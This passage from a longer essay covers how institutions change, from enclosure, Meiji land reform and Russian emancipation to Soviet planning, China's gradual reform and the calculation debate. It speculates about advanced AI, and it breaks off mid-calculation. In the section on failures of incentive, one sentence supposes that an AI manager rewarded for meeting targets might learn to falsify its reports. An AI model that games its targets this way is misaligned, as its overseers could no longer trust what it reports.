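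A critical juncture is a short period in which a shock makes several institutional outcomes possible and small differences decide among them. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, add that powerful people have more options than usual during these periods, and that their choices matter more. They complain that scholars often use the idea casually, and that some explain the outcome by earlier conditions. By their standard, the Black Death is a doubtful example, because the earlier strength of towns and lords may explain much of what followed.

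### Drift, tipping and imposition

Institutions drift when many small changes add up to a result nobody decided on. English peasants, for example, left farms with bad terms until serfdom had almost disappeared. Institutions tip when people switch quickly because others are switching. According to Young, foot-binding lasted for centuries in China and then almost vanished within a generation. A state imposes an institution when it changes the rules and enforces them.

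One route to institutional change can lead into another, as when drift ends in tipping. Greif and Laitin (2004) argue in *A theory of endogenous institutional change* that an institution can gradually undermine itself, but that people abandon it only when the damage reaches a critical level. Governments also often confirm in law what people already do, as Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2013) note in *Institutional Persistence and Change*. In South Africa, individual firms and trade unions were negotiating non-racial terms of work years before the government conceded non-racial elections.

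### A game with two conventions

Simple games can explain why a society might keep an institution that serves everyone badly. Suppose people meet in pairs, and each follows one of two conventions, such as rent paid in labour (A) or rent paid in money (B). Two people who follow A get 2 each, and two who follow B get 3 each. If one follows A and the other B, they cannot make a deal and both get 0.

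Let *p* be the share of people who follow B. Someone who meets others at random can expect

from A: 2 × (1 − p)

from B: 3 × p

B is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 2 − 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.4. Followers of A then have reason to switch to B, while below 0.4 followers of B have reason to switch to A. If everyone follows A, a person who switches alone sees their payoff fall from 2 to 0, so everyone may stay with A even if they all know that B would be better.

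Belloc and Bowles (2013) derive the general rule in *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions*. If convention A has a payoff of *a* and convention B a payoff of *b*, the share of people who must adopt B before others gain by switching is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 2, a new technology that raised *b* from 3 to 8 would lower this threshold from 40 to 20 per cent. But no payoff, however large, would lower it to zero, so some people would still have to switch at a loss.

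Chance alone could carry a small group past the threshold, but for a whole country the wait would be far too long. In Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*, people usually choose the best reply to what they have seen others do, but occasionally make mistakes. Suppose each person has a 10 per cent chance of trying B in any year. In a group of 10, at least five must try it in the same year, which would happen about once in 610 years. In a group of 20, at least nine must do so, and the average wait is nearly 17,000 years.

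Change comes sooner when people act together. If the 20 people always switched in pairs, they would behave like a group of 10, and the wait would fall to about 610 years. This is one reason unions and congregations matter in such changes. A respected leader can also set an example, though Young points out that prominent people have more to lose if nobody follows.

Money or force can also get people to switch from A to B. When 20 per cent of people follow B, a follower of A expects 1.6 and a follower of B only 0.6, so a subsidy slightly above 1 would make switching worthwhile. The state could withdraw the subsidy once *p* passed 0.4. The state could instead fine followers of A. A fine above 2 would make people switch even if they expected nobody else to, as long as they believed the state would collect it.

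The game leaves out conflict, because everyone prefers B. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) studies a version in which the rich do better under one convention and the poor under the other. Poor people then have a reason to defy the unequal convention deliberately. Some laboratory evidence supports this behaviour. In an experiment the paper cites, about 21 per cent of subjects departed from their best reply when it was the option they liked less, and about 2 per cent when it was the option they preferred. But the poor usually outnumber the rich, so a large enough share of them will rarely defy the convention simultaneously, and it can last a very long time.

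Defiance works in this game because the rich also get 0 when the two sides fail to agree. Owners who no longer needed workers would still get something without an agreement. Advanced AI might lower the threshold by making some other arrangement more productive, but it might also deprive ordinary people of their usual way of reaching that threshold.

### Enclosure in England

Before enclosure, a typical English farmer held scattered strips in large open fields, and villagers had rights to graze animals or cut fuel on shared land. Enclosure abolished these rights and turned the strips into compact private farms. Enclosure began in the Middle Ages. A whole parish could enclose only if every landowner agreed. Elsewhere, owners enclosed land piece by piece, which was a form of drift.

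In the eighteenth century, Parliament began to overrule owners who refused to enclose their land. Landowners sent it a draft bill, and it usually required the consent of those who held three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value. The consent of villagers who used the common but owned no land did not count. If the bill passed, commissioners heard claims and divided up the parish. Those in Kingston Deverill, in Wiltshire, worked from June 1782 to August 1785. Enclosure cost an average of at least £12 an acre, so a farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times the farm's annual income.

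Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, measured the effects of enclosure using about 3,600 parishes, of which 1,163 had enclosed through Parliament. Parishes that were already partly enclosed had less to gain and were less likely to petition, so comparing parishes directly would mislead. They instead predicted each parish's chance of enclosure from the success of its neighbours' petitions, which would have faced similar committees of MPs. They estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent and the Gini coefficient for the value of landholdings by 0.22, compared with a mean of 0.74.

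The 45 per cent estimate applies only to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chances in Parliament, and these probably had the most to gain. For the average parish, Heldring and colleagues estimate an effect 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or a gain of roughly 10 per cent. The economic historian Robert Allen had earlier found a difference of only 1.9 per cent between enclosed and open parishes. Enclosure probably raised yields, but how much is still in dispute.

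The rise in inequality fits with research cited by the Cato Institute (2023), which found that the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire fell by 21 per cent after enclosure but did not change in unenclosed parishes. Marx called enclosure robbery. Most historians now think the commissioners followed the law carefully, but the law gave the most weight to the largest landowners.

### Japan after 1868

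Japan's new rules came from the central government. In January 1868 samurai from a few south-western domains overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, in the name of the Meiji emperor. Western warships had forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, and the new leaders wanted a state strong enough to resist such pressure. They inherited more than 260 domains, whose lords collected taxes, mostly in rice, and paid hereditary stipends to their samurai.

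In 1869 Japan's lords formally returned their lands to the emperor but stayed on as governors. In 1871 the government abolished the domains. It took over the lords' debts and gave them generous incomes, which helps explain why they resisted so little. In 1872 it lifted a 1643 ban on selling farmland, and in 1873 it introduced a land tax of 3 per cent of assessed value, which the registered owner had to pay in money. Officials then had to identify an owner and set a value for every plot, and they finished in 1881.

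Peasants and samurai resisted more than the lords had. After peasants rioted over the land tax in 1876, the government cut the rate to 2.5 per cent. The government also replaced the samurai's stipends with bonds in 1876, and in 1877 its new conscript army defeated a large samurai rebellion in Satsuma, one of the domains that had brought the government to power.

Tenants worked a little under 30 per cent of farmland in the early 1870s and about 40 per cent by the early 1890s. By Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person rose by almost 90 per cent between 1870 and 1913. The reforms covered nearly the whole country at once, so neither figure isolates their effect. Falling prices in the early 1880s also made many indebted farmers sell, and foreign trade and machinery contributed to growth. Long before 1872, peasants were evading the ban on land sales by pawning land that they did not expect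 to redeem, so part of the reform legalised what they already did.

### Russia's emancipation of the serfs

Russian officials had discussed freeing the serfs since the late eighteenth century, but only defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–6 made the government act. In February 1861 it granted personal freedom to all privately owned serfs, about 43 per cent of the rural population of European Russia. Landlords could no longer sell or punish them, or raise their dues.

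Transferring the land took longer. By 1863, each peasant commune, the village body that held land jointly, had to sign a charter with its landlord fixing the rent. Communes and landlords agreed on about half of the charters, and local officials imposed the rest. The commune then had to buy the land, mostly with a state loan that peasants would repay over 49 years. Landlords and communes signed the purchase contracts between 1862 and 1882.

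In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017) compared Russian provinces with many and few serfs before and after serfdom was abolished in 1861, allowing for each province's own trend. In an average province, the reform raised grain yields relative to seed by 16.5 per cent, equal to about 39 years of ordinary progress. Industrial output rose by 48 per cent. Army recruits from private estates were 1.35 centimetres taller if they were born after emancipation, a sign that their families ate better. In the version published in 2018, they describe the serf provinces' catch-up as significant but partial.

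All of the gain in yields came from personal freedom and fixed dues. Under serfdom, a family that grew more grain risked owing more the next year, and fixed dues removed that risk at once. The land reform offset nearly half of the gain. It strengthened communes that periodically redistributed plots, so a family that improved its soil might lose it to a neighbour. Many peasants also resented the settlement. Conflicts over land broke out in 1905 and again in 1917, as Kofanov (2025) recounts in *Economics of Russian Serfdom through Turgenev's Eyes*. The government cancelled the remaining loan payments from 1907.

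### How long the changes took

| Case | First legal measure | Legal change largely complete | Duration | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure in England | Between 1700 and 1750 | About 1900 | 150 to 200 years | Began in the Middle Ages, by local agreement |
| Land and tax reform in Japan | 1869 | 1881 | 12 years | Peasants already traded land informally |
| Emancipation in Russia | 1861 | 1882 | 21 years | Dues became fixed at once; communes kept redistributing land |

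The starting date for enclosure depends on the source. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* dates Parliament's enclosure procedure to around 1700, while Heldring and colleagues begin at 1750. The end date of a change also depends partly on what is counted. Russia's reform took a day if only the grant of personal freedom counts, but 46 years if it includes the period when peasants were still paying for their land.

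Change was much faster when governments imposed it than when it depended on local owners applying. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but one would expect this difference, since a government that can enforce its decision does not need to wait for enough owners to agree. Japan and Russia also acted after military humiliation, when their rulers had more reason than usual to override landed elites.

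### Which delays AI could shorten

Paperwork accounts for little of the time these changes took. The commissioners' work took about three years in one English parish, but enclosure took at least 150 years across the country, mainly because owners applied only when they expected to gain. Russia provides a better test. After a rebellion in Poland, the government made the land purchases compulsory in nine western provinces and completed them by 1863. Elsewhere, the same kind of purchase took up to two decades. Landlords in debt to the state had a reason to wait, because a sale would cancel the debt but leave them with little cash and no more rent.

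AI could still save time on drafting and administration. Japan's officials spent eight years registering and valuing land, and software using satellite images and digital records might do most of a similar job in months. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to draft and revise laws, and forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Its government faces no elected opposition, but in a country with one, opponents could use the same tools to write objections and lawsuits.

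Persuasion might also become faster. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that conversations with AI models changed political opinions in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But changing opinions may not be enough, since people in the convention game can prefer B and still follow A if they don't believe that others will switch too. A system that let people promise to switch once 40 per cent had signed up could help, and it would not require advanced AI.

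AI could make the most difference in enforcement. Japan's government needed a conscript army to defeat the samurai, and Russia's government needed local officials to impose charters. Automated forces and administrators could do this work for a majority that wanted to share ownership or for a small group that wanted to end shared ownership.

Settling conflicts of interest would be harder to speed up. An AI system could calculate a fair price for a company's shares in seconds, but its owners would not have to accept it. Compensation can help, as it did with Japan's lords, though someone has to pay for it. Legitimacy also takes time. English landowners had to post their plans on the church door for three Sundays so that people could object, and faster software would not help people decide any sooner whether a plan was fair. A government could skip the time for objections, but people who thought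 the result unjust might evade it or try to reverse it, as Russian peasants did.

Delay would also favour existing owners. Russian landlords who put off a sale kept collecting rent. If AI moved most income from workers to owners within a few years, and a dispute over ownership lasted two decades, as Russia's did, the owners could spend that income on defending their position throughout the dispute.

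## Planned economies in practice, and the return to markets

In 1980 about a third of the world's people lived in countries where the state owned most industry and told it what to make. These countries are the largest test so far of an alternative to capitalism in an industrial economy. The Soviet Union was the first and lasted longest. It tried to abolish markets during the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution. The attempt ended in collapse, and by 1921 output per head was 63 per cent below its 1913 level. The government retreated to a mixed economy under the New Economic Policy, which let peasants farm for themselves and sell their grain. Joseph Stalin ended that policy, and by the mid-1930s the state owned everything important and allocated resources by instruction, as Gregory recounts in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*.

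### How Soviet planning worked

The party's leaders set priorities. The state planning committee, Gosplan, turned these into output targets for ministries, which divided them among their factories. To check that the targets were consistent, Gosplan drew up a "material balance" for each major product. One side listed where the product would come from, including new output, stocks and imports, and the other listed who would use it.

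The difficulty was that correcting one balance upset others. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 1 tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, for props and machinery. If tractor factories need another 100 tonnes of steel, the mines must dig 100 more tonnes of coal, which uses 10 tonnes of steel, which needs 10 tonnes of coal, and so on. The extra steel required is

100 + 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 111 tonnes

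A planner who stopped after the first step would leave the country 11 tonnes short. Gosplan did these calculations by hand for decades and could follow only a few steps. It often dealt with a shortage by cutting deliveries to low-priority users, such as makers of consumer goods.

Planning was also less comprehensive than its reputation suggests. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, survey evidence from Stalin's archives on how little administrators could allocate. According to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, final plans often arrived late or never, plans for different industries contradicted each other, and the centre planned only a limited number of products. They cite a study of vehicle requests in 1933 that tested whether economic planning or an exchange of political favours explained who received vehicles, and rejected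 planning.

The Soviet state bank kept two kinds of money apart. Factories used bank transfers to pay each other for purchases the plan allowed, and cash to pay their workers. A factory with more money than it needed for materials therefore could not use the surplus to raise wages. The separation mostly held, but the bank issued more cash than the plan called for during nearly the whole Soviet period. Because the state fixed shop prices, much of the excess led to queues and shortages instead of higher prices.

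A factory director who missed a monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, according to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010). But a director who beat the target by a wide margin could expect a higher one the next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. So the safest course was to pass the target narrowly and hide any spare capacity. Because supplies were unreliable, factories also hoarded materials and workers, and sent out agents known as *tolkachi*, or "pushers", to barter for supplies they had not received through the plan. Much of this trade was illegal, but many factories could not have met their targets without it.

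### Industrial growth and famine

Soviet industry grew very quickly at first. Between 1928 and 1940 the output of pig iron rose 4.5 times, of electricity 9 times and of machine tools 20 times, according to Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*. Robert Allen gives these growth rates for the whole economy in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001):

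| Annual growth, per cent | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

In the same years the state forced peasants to give up their land and animals to collective farms, which had to deliver grain at low prices. It deported more than 2 million people as *kulaks*, or rich peasants. In 1932–33 between 5 and 10.8 million people died in a famine that was worst in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Research that Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe finds that collectivisation explains up to 52 per cent of the excess deaths in Ukraine, and that bad weather, whose role historians long debated, explains at most 8 per cent. It also finds that the 1933 harvest was about average.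 The state took more grain from areas where more Ukrainians lived, and death rates in those areas were higher even outside Ukraine.

### Whether planning caused the growth

Russia's economy would have grown under almost any system that moved peasants into factories. By one estimate, farming employed 87 per cent of workers in 1928 but produced only 48 per cent of output. If productivity in each sector had stayed the same, moving a tenth of all workers out of farming would have raised output by about 34 per cent. This figure is very sensitive to the estimate of farm employment. With the 74 per cent share that Cheremukhin and colleagues used in 2012, the gain would be about 14 per cent.

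In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Allen ranks the Soviet Union just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century, and argues that it would not have done so well without planned state industry. His simulations start with an economy that invests as Russia did in the 1920s and hires workers only when they are profitable. By 1939 it has 163 billion roubles of capital outside farming. Putting more machinery and construction back into heavy industry raises this to 259 billion. Giving firms high targets, and credit to hire people they could not profitably employ, raises it to 318 billion. Collectivisation, which killed millions of people, adds the least, 8 per cent, and brings the total to 344 billion, almost exactly the actual figure.

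Cheremukhin and colleagues reach a much less favourable result in a 2013 paper with the same title as their 2012 presentation. They measure the obstacles that kept workers and capital on farms under the tsars, and project what would have happened if those obstacles had stayed the same. Compared with that projection, Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16 per cent afterwards. Someone born in 1928 ended up about 1 per cent worse off, not counting the harm from repression. In a later version, they find that planning moved people into industry quickly, but productivity fell 10 per cent below the tsarist trend in farming and 7 per cent below it in manufacturing, so total output ended up roughly on the tsarist trend.

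The disagreement is largely about how the economy would have performed without Stalin's policies. If the New Economic Policy had continued and productivity had grown by 0.5 per cent a year, as under the tsars, Stalin's economy would have caught up with it by the end of the 1930s and perhaps passed it. If productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year, as in Japan, the mixed economy would have easily outperformed Stalin's. Another study uses the paths of other countries to predict Russia's path without the revolution. It generally finds that Russia would have been poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was, though its results for that decade are unstable. Living standards are also disputed. Allen estimates that consumption per head rose by a quarter in the 1930s, while Soviet household surveys suggest that people ate somewhat less.

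Only part of Allen's case for planning withstands these criticisms. Targets and cheap credit plausibly put idle people to work, but that supports planning only in a poor country with surplus labour, and the Soviet Union had used up its surplus by about 1970. Both sides agree that continuing the New Economic Policy without collectivisation would probably have been better than what happened.

### The slowdown after 1970

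Allen blames the Soviet slowdown on bad investment and the arms race. In his view, factories carried out the plans, but the plans "did not make sense". Japan built nine large new steel mills on the coast and supplied them with cheap imported ore. Soviet planners also built some good new mills, but then spent more and more on refitting cramped old ones, although Gosplan's own studies found that adding capacity there cost 55 per cent more. Between 1975 and 1985, capital in iron and steel grew by 55 per cent, while output grew by only 10 per cent. Planners also spent heavily on remote Siberian mines and oilfields because they wanted the country to be self-sufficient.

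Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that the command economy failed mainly because it could not give people incentives. Allen objects that the incentives to innovate were just as weak in the 1950s, when growth was fast. The best reply is that incentives to innovate matter more as a country gets richer. A poor country can copy foreign machines, but once it has copied them, it must invent its own. A Soviet manager who stopped production to try a new method risked losing the month's bonus. This explanation is plausible, though Zhuravskaya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it systematically.

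### Planning for war in Britain and the United States

Capitalist countries have used economic planning too. At the height of the Second World War, military spending took more than 40 per cent of national output in the United States and over half in Britain. American factories made about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, compared with about 6,000 in 1940.

The first American method, giving urgent orders a priority rating, worked badly because officials issued so many top ratings that a top rating no longer guaranteed any steel. In 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan replaced this method with rationing of steel, copper and aluminium. The armed forces and other agencies stated their needs, and the War Production Board divided each quarter's expected supply among them. The agencies then passed shares down to contractors and subcontractors. Almost every weapon and machine needed these metals,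 so controlling them was enough to steer the output of thousands of products. In Britain labour was the scarcest resource, and the war cabinet budgeted workers in much the same way.

Wartime planners had an easier task than Gosplan. Most people agreed that the country needed ships, aircraft and shells, and put up with dull food and few clothes, so officials did not have to work out which consumer goods people would have liked best. The planners could also use prices that had formed in markets. In 1942 the American government froze most prices at their March levels, which still gave a fair idea of the relative costs of materials. These prices would have become less accurate every year, but the war ended before this mattered much. Firms also stayed private, earned profits, and kept their own managers, accounts and suppliers, so officials could leave most of the detail to them.

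Even so, planners struggled to coordinate production. Ely Devons, an economist who worked in Britain's Ministry of Aircraft Production, described in *Planning in Practice* (1950) how hard it was to match the output of engines, propellers and airframes when the official programmes were too optimistic. The wartime economies show that a state can redirect an industrial economy towards a few goals within two or three years. They are much weaker evidence about peacetime, when people want different things and would not accept the controls for long.

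### Failures of knowledge and failures of incentive

Planning sometimes fails because nobody has recorded or worked out what the planner needs to know. It can also fail because people who have the information gain by hiding it, or because acting on it would hurt someone powerful. Better computers would help much more with missing information than with these incentive problems.

Soviet energy policy suffered from failures of both knowledge and incentive. In 1980 the country used 0.95 tonnes of oil, or its equivalent in other fuels, for every 1,000 dollars of output, nearly twice the average for rich countries. By 1988 the rich countries had cut their use to 0.41 tonnes, while Soviet use had risen to 0.99. Planners wanted to save energy, but most factories, farms and homes had no meters, so nobody knew who was wasting gas. Meters alone would not have solved the problem, because many factories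 expected the state to cover their bills, so raising the price of energy did little.

Incentives also failed by encouraging false reporting. Managers added imaginary goods to their reports so often that Russian had a word for it, *pripiski*. Buyers usually noticed when goods did not arrive, so the fraud tended to need their help. Army inspectors, who were supposed to reject bad weapons, sometimes helped factories overstate quantities in return for better quality. Superiors were often complicit too, because they won promotion when their subordinates met the plan. The party's control commission looked into about 1,000 complaints a year in the late 1950s, but only 101 cases between 1943 and 1962 concerned this kind of fraud.

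The most public case began when Nikita Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption. Harrison describes how the party chief of Riazan province, Aleksei Larionov, promised enormous increases in meat production, and other regions followed. Farmers slaughtered breeding animals and horses, and officials counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces. The fraud became a national scandal in 1961, and Larionov shot himself. In China during the Great Leap Forward, officials who had claimed record harvests had to hand over grain as if the harvests were real, which contributed to a famine that killed perhaps 15 to 45 million people between 1959 and 1961.

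The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified a more general problem, the soft budget constraint. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects someone to rescue it when it makes a loss. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* treats this as a problem of commitment. For example, a ministry spends 100 million roubles on a factory and then learns that finishing it will take another 100 million. The finished factory would be worth 150 million. If the ministry gives up, it loses the 100 million it has already spent. If it pays, it will have spent 200 million on a factory worth 150 million, a loss of only 50 million, so it pays. Managers who foresee this have little reason to propose sound projects or control their costs. A threat to let the factory fail would discipline them if they believed it, but they know the ministry would not carry it out.

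No one in this example lacks information when the rescue is decided. A better forecast could have stopped the project before it began, but once the first 100 million has been spent, a perfect calculation would still favor paying. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) note in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* that economists apply the idea to market economies too, and the bank rescues of 2008 are an obvious case. Market economies have an advantage, though, because many lenders and investors can each refuse to pay, whereas a planned economy has one source of money and a government that is held responsible for every closure.

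| Failure | Main cause | What better computation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that did not fit together | Knowledge | Largely repair it, given accurate data |
| Wasted gas | Knowledge and incentive | Help only once there are meters and users bear the cost |
| False output reports | Incentive | Catch many of them with sensors and cross-checks, if superiors want to know |
| Rescue of loss-making firms | Incentive | Reject some bad projects early; little after that |
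| Seizure of grain during a famine | Political power | Nothing, and it could make the seizures more thorough |

Advanced AI would remove one large incentive problem, that of getting people to work hard. The Soviet state relied partly on force for this. Under laws passed in 1940 and 1941, courts punished about 13 million people with fines or compulsory labour for offences such as missing work. Machines would need neither bonuses nor threats, but ministers and regional chiefs would still want their own projects to survive, and an AI manager rewarded for meeting targets might learn to falsify its reports too. Theorists have long disputed whether computers could solve the remaining problem of knowledge.

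### China's gradual exit

China's move away from planning began in its villages. In late 1978, 18 households in Xiaogang, a poor village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide the collective's land among themselves. Under the household contracts that soon spread, the collective still owned the land, but each family farmed its own plot, delivered a fixed quota to the state and kept or sold the rest. Local officials tolerated the practice before Beijing approved it. About 1 per cent of production teams used such contracts in 1979, and 98 per cent did by the end of 1983.

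China's grain output rose from 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984. The household contracts do not account for all of the increase, because the state also raised the prices it paid farmers and fertiliser became more plentiful. Justin Yifu Lin, in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), compared how quickly provinces adopted the contracts and attributed about half of the growth in crop output to them. Other economists give more weight to better seeds. Growth in grain output then stalled in 1985, as one would expect if the contracts had produced a one-time increase in effort.

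In industry, China let a market grow alongside the plan. A steelworks might have to deliver 100 tonnes at a plan price of 600 yuan a tonne, but could sell anything above that at a market price of 1,000. If an extra tonne cost 800 yuan to make, the works now had a reason to make it. Buyers entitled to cheap steel still got it, so few people lost by the reform, as Lau, Qian and Roland explain in *Reform without Losers* (2000). The arrangement also weakened the ratchet effect, because producing more did not have to lead to a higher quota, much as fixed dues had freed Russian serfs to grow more grain. Its great weakness was corruption by officials, who bought goods at the plan price and resold them at the market price. Anger about this fed the protests of 1989. The state fixed the prices of 97 per cent of retail goods in 1978 but only about 9 per cent by 1995.

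China's official figures, which probably exaggerate somewhat, show output growing by nearly 10 per cent a year over this period. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, tried to imitate these reforms, but he faced stronger opponents than China's reformers had, including the defence and energy industries and the managers of large subsidised farms. China also had about 30 provinces that could each try out reforms, because each had a fairly complete economy of its own. In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev had handed industry to more than 100 regional councils in the 1950s, many so specialised that they depended on one another and suffered when their leaders stopped cooperating.

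### Eastern Europe's sudden exit

After 1989 most of eastern Europe, and then the former Soviet republics, freed prices and began to sell state firms within a few years. Output fell everywhere, but by very different amounts. The World Bank's *Transition* (2002) puts the total fall at 6 per cent over two years in Poland, 15 per cent in Hungary, 40 per cent in Russia, 59 per cent in Ukraine and 78 per cent in Georgia. In Uzbekistan, which reformed very little, output fell by 18 per cent. By 2000 Poland produced 44 per cent more than in 1990, while Russia produced about a third less.

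These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because they count Soviet tanks and unwanted shoes as output and miss much private trade that sellers hid from the tax office. But the loss still did real harm. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to less than 58 in 1994, although the end of a campaign against alcohol was probably part of the reason.

Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer offer one explanation in *Disorganization* (1997). Under planning, a factory often had a single supplier for each part. Once suppliers were free to sell elsewhere, one that left for a better offer could stop a whole chain of production, even if the chain was worth more than the offer. New borders did similar damage. Trade between republics fell sharply, and output fell further where the push for independence had been stronger. Georgia also had a civil war. Uzbekistan reformed slowly and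 had only a mild recession, but it also had cotton and gold to export and little heavy industry to lose. The speed of reform therefore explains only part of the differences between countries.

A privately owned economy run by AI could be hard to leave for similar reasons. If a few firms supplied the chips, models and power that everything else depended on, a sudden change of control could interrupt production throughout the economy. China's method of adding a second system alongside the first would be less risky, provided the owners of the first allowed it.

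### Whether rivalry between states selected for markets

By the mid-1990s only a few countries, among them North Korea and Cuba, still planned most of their production. This looks like the selection that Parsons expected, in which societies that restrict markets too much fall behind. The divided countries are the best evidence. East and West Germany had shared a language, laws and industrial history until 1945, yet by 1990 an East German worker produced well under half as much as a West German one. Rivals' success also influenced reformers directly. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in autumn 1978, just before China began the reforms he led.

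Military rivalry favoured market economies less clearly. The Soviet Union defeated Germany in a war of mass production, and later became the only strategic rival of the United States, although its economy was less than half as large. To do this, it diverted resources from the rest of the economy. American intelligence estimated that defence took 12 per cent of output in the late 1960s and 16 per cent in the early 1980s, and the military employed many of the best engineers. No foreign army overthrew the system. Some historians blame the country's bankruptcy on the fall in oil prices in the 1980s, while a statistical study that Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite gives more weight to failed policies and the break-up of the union.

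There were also fewer independent trials of planning than the number of failures suggests. Soviet troops imposed planning on most of eastern Europe, and China copied it from Soviet advisers, so these were closer to one repeated experiment than a dozen separate ones. Every trial of any size combined planning with a one-party dictatorship, and most began in poor countries that then cut themselves off from much of world trade. Rivalry tested that combination, but not planning by an elected government in a rich country for longer than a war. It barely tested planning with computers, since a coup ended Chile's Cybersyn project after about two years. Yugoslavia tried worker-managed firms that sold in markets, but debt and then war ended that experiment before anyone could separate its economic faults from the country's political ones.

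Every country so far has also needed human effort to compete, and markets were better than planning at motivating it. Advanced AI would remove that handicap for a planned economy, but planners would still have to find out what people wanted and abandon failed projects. A government that kept supplying chips and electricity to a failing project because a minister had backed it would waste resources that a rival could put to better use.

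## Could AI plan an economy?

The calculation problem is whether a planner without markets can know and compute enough to allocate resources well. The planner has three tasks, which people often treat as one: computing an allocation, collecting the facts it requires, and learning things that nobody knows until people have had a choice, such as how many would buy a product that does not exist yet. Ordinary computers can already do most of the computing, and AI could make the facts much easier to collect. Economists still disagree about whether any planner could learn what people would choose.

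### Prices for goods that nobody sells

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises accepted that a socialist state could distribute consumer goods sensibly. If everyone received the same coupons, beer drinkers would swap their soft drinks for teetotallers' beer, and officials could observe exchange rates such as five cigarettes for one cigar. But he argued that capital goods, such as machines, materials and buildings, would have no prices, because a state that owned all of them would never trade them.

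One of Mises's examples is a choice between using a river to generate electricity and extending a coal mine. The dam might need more concrete, and the mine more timber and labour. An engineer can use market prices to convert every item into money and compare the totals, but without prices there is no way to add tonnes of material to hours of labour. A household can manage without such sums because one person can follow the work from start to finish, but Mises thought that an economy of many interdependent factories could not. He noted that state-owned firms in a capitalist country avoid the problem by relying on the market economy around them. Wartime planners in Britain and America later did much the same.

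In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. In his scheme, as Jacek Kochanowicz describes it in a 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, the state owns the factories, but consumers shop freely and the board announces a price for every input. Managers must choose the cheapest method of production and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. If factories want 100 tonnes of steel at the announced price and the mills offer only 90, the board raises the price. If steel piles up, the board lowers the price.

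Lange's scheme answers Mises in principle, because a price can measure scarcity whoever sets it. It is also closer to a market than to central planning, since the board sets prices and leaves quantities to the managers. Hayek asked what would make these managers keep their costs down, and how the board could check without a large number of inspectors. The board would also have to adjust a great many prices. The Soviet government set 22 million, according to Yuri Maltsev's foreword to the same edition. Software could revise that many prices every day, but managers would still have reasons to hide spare capacity and to expect a rescue if they lost money.

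### Hayek on scattered knowledge

In his 1945 article, Hayek objected that nobody has complete data on tastes, resources and techniques. In much of this debate, economists had assumed that someone did, and asked whether that person could work out the best use of the resources. One person knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, and another that a machine is standing idle or that a warehouse holds surplus stock. Official statistics lose much of this knowledge because they add together things that differ in place and quality.

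Prices let people respond to events they have never heard of. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it and switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. A planner would have to hear of the closure and then find out which of thousands of users could most easily do without tin. Hayek added that even a planner who knew everything would need something like prices. Without a number for how important each scarce resource is, the planner would have to work out the whole plan again after every small change.

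Economists often describe Hayek's argument as one about tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot readily put into words or data, though many of his examples are not tacit. A shipper can easily write down which steamer is half empty. The difficulty is that this fact is local and will be out of date tomorrow, but a tracking device could now report it every minute. A cheesemaker's sense of when the curd is ready is much harder to collect, although AI models can learn some skills of this kind from recordings of people at work.

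If advanced AI did the work of production, most know-how would move from people into software. The software's owner could copy that know-how even if nobody could put it into words, but knowledge of what people want would still be in their heads.

### A plan for two goods

The arithmetic of planning is simple once someone has supplied the facts. Input–output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, starts with a table of recipes. Suppose an economy makes only grain and fuel. A unit of grain takes 0.2 units of grain, as seed, and 0.1 units of fuel. A unit of fuel takes 0.3 units of grain, as raw material, and 0.4 units of fuel, for heat. People want to consume 9 units of each. Total output has to cover what the farms and distilleries use up as well as what people consume:

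grain = 0.2 × grain + 0.3 × fuel + 9

fuel = 0.1 × grain + 0.4 × fuel + 9

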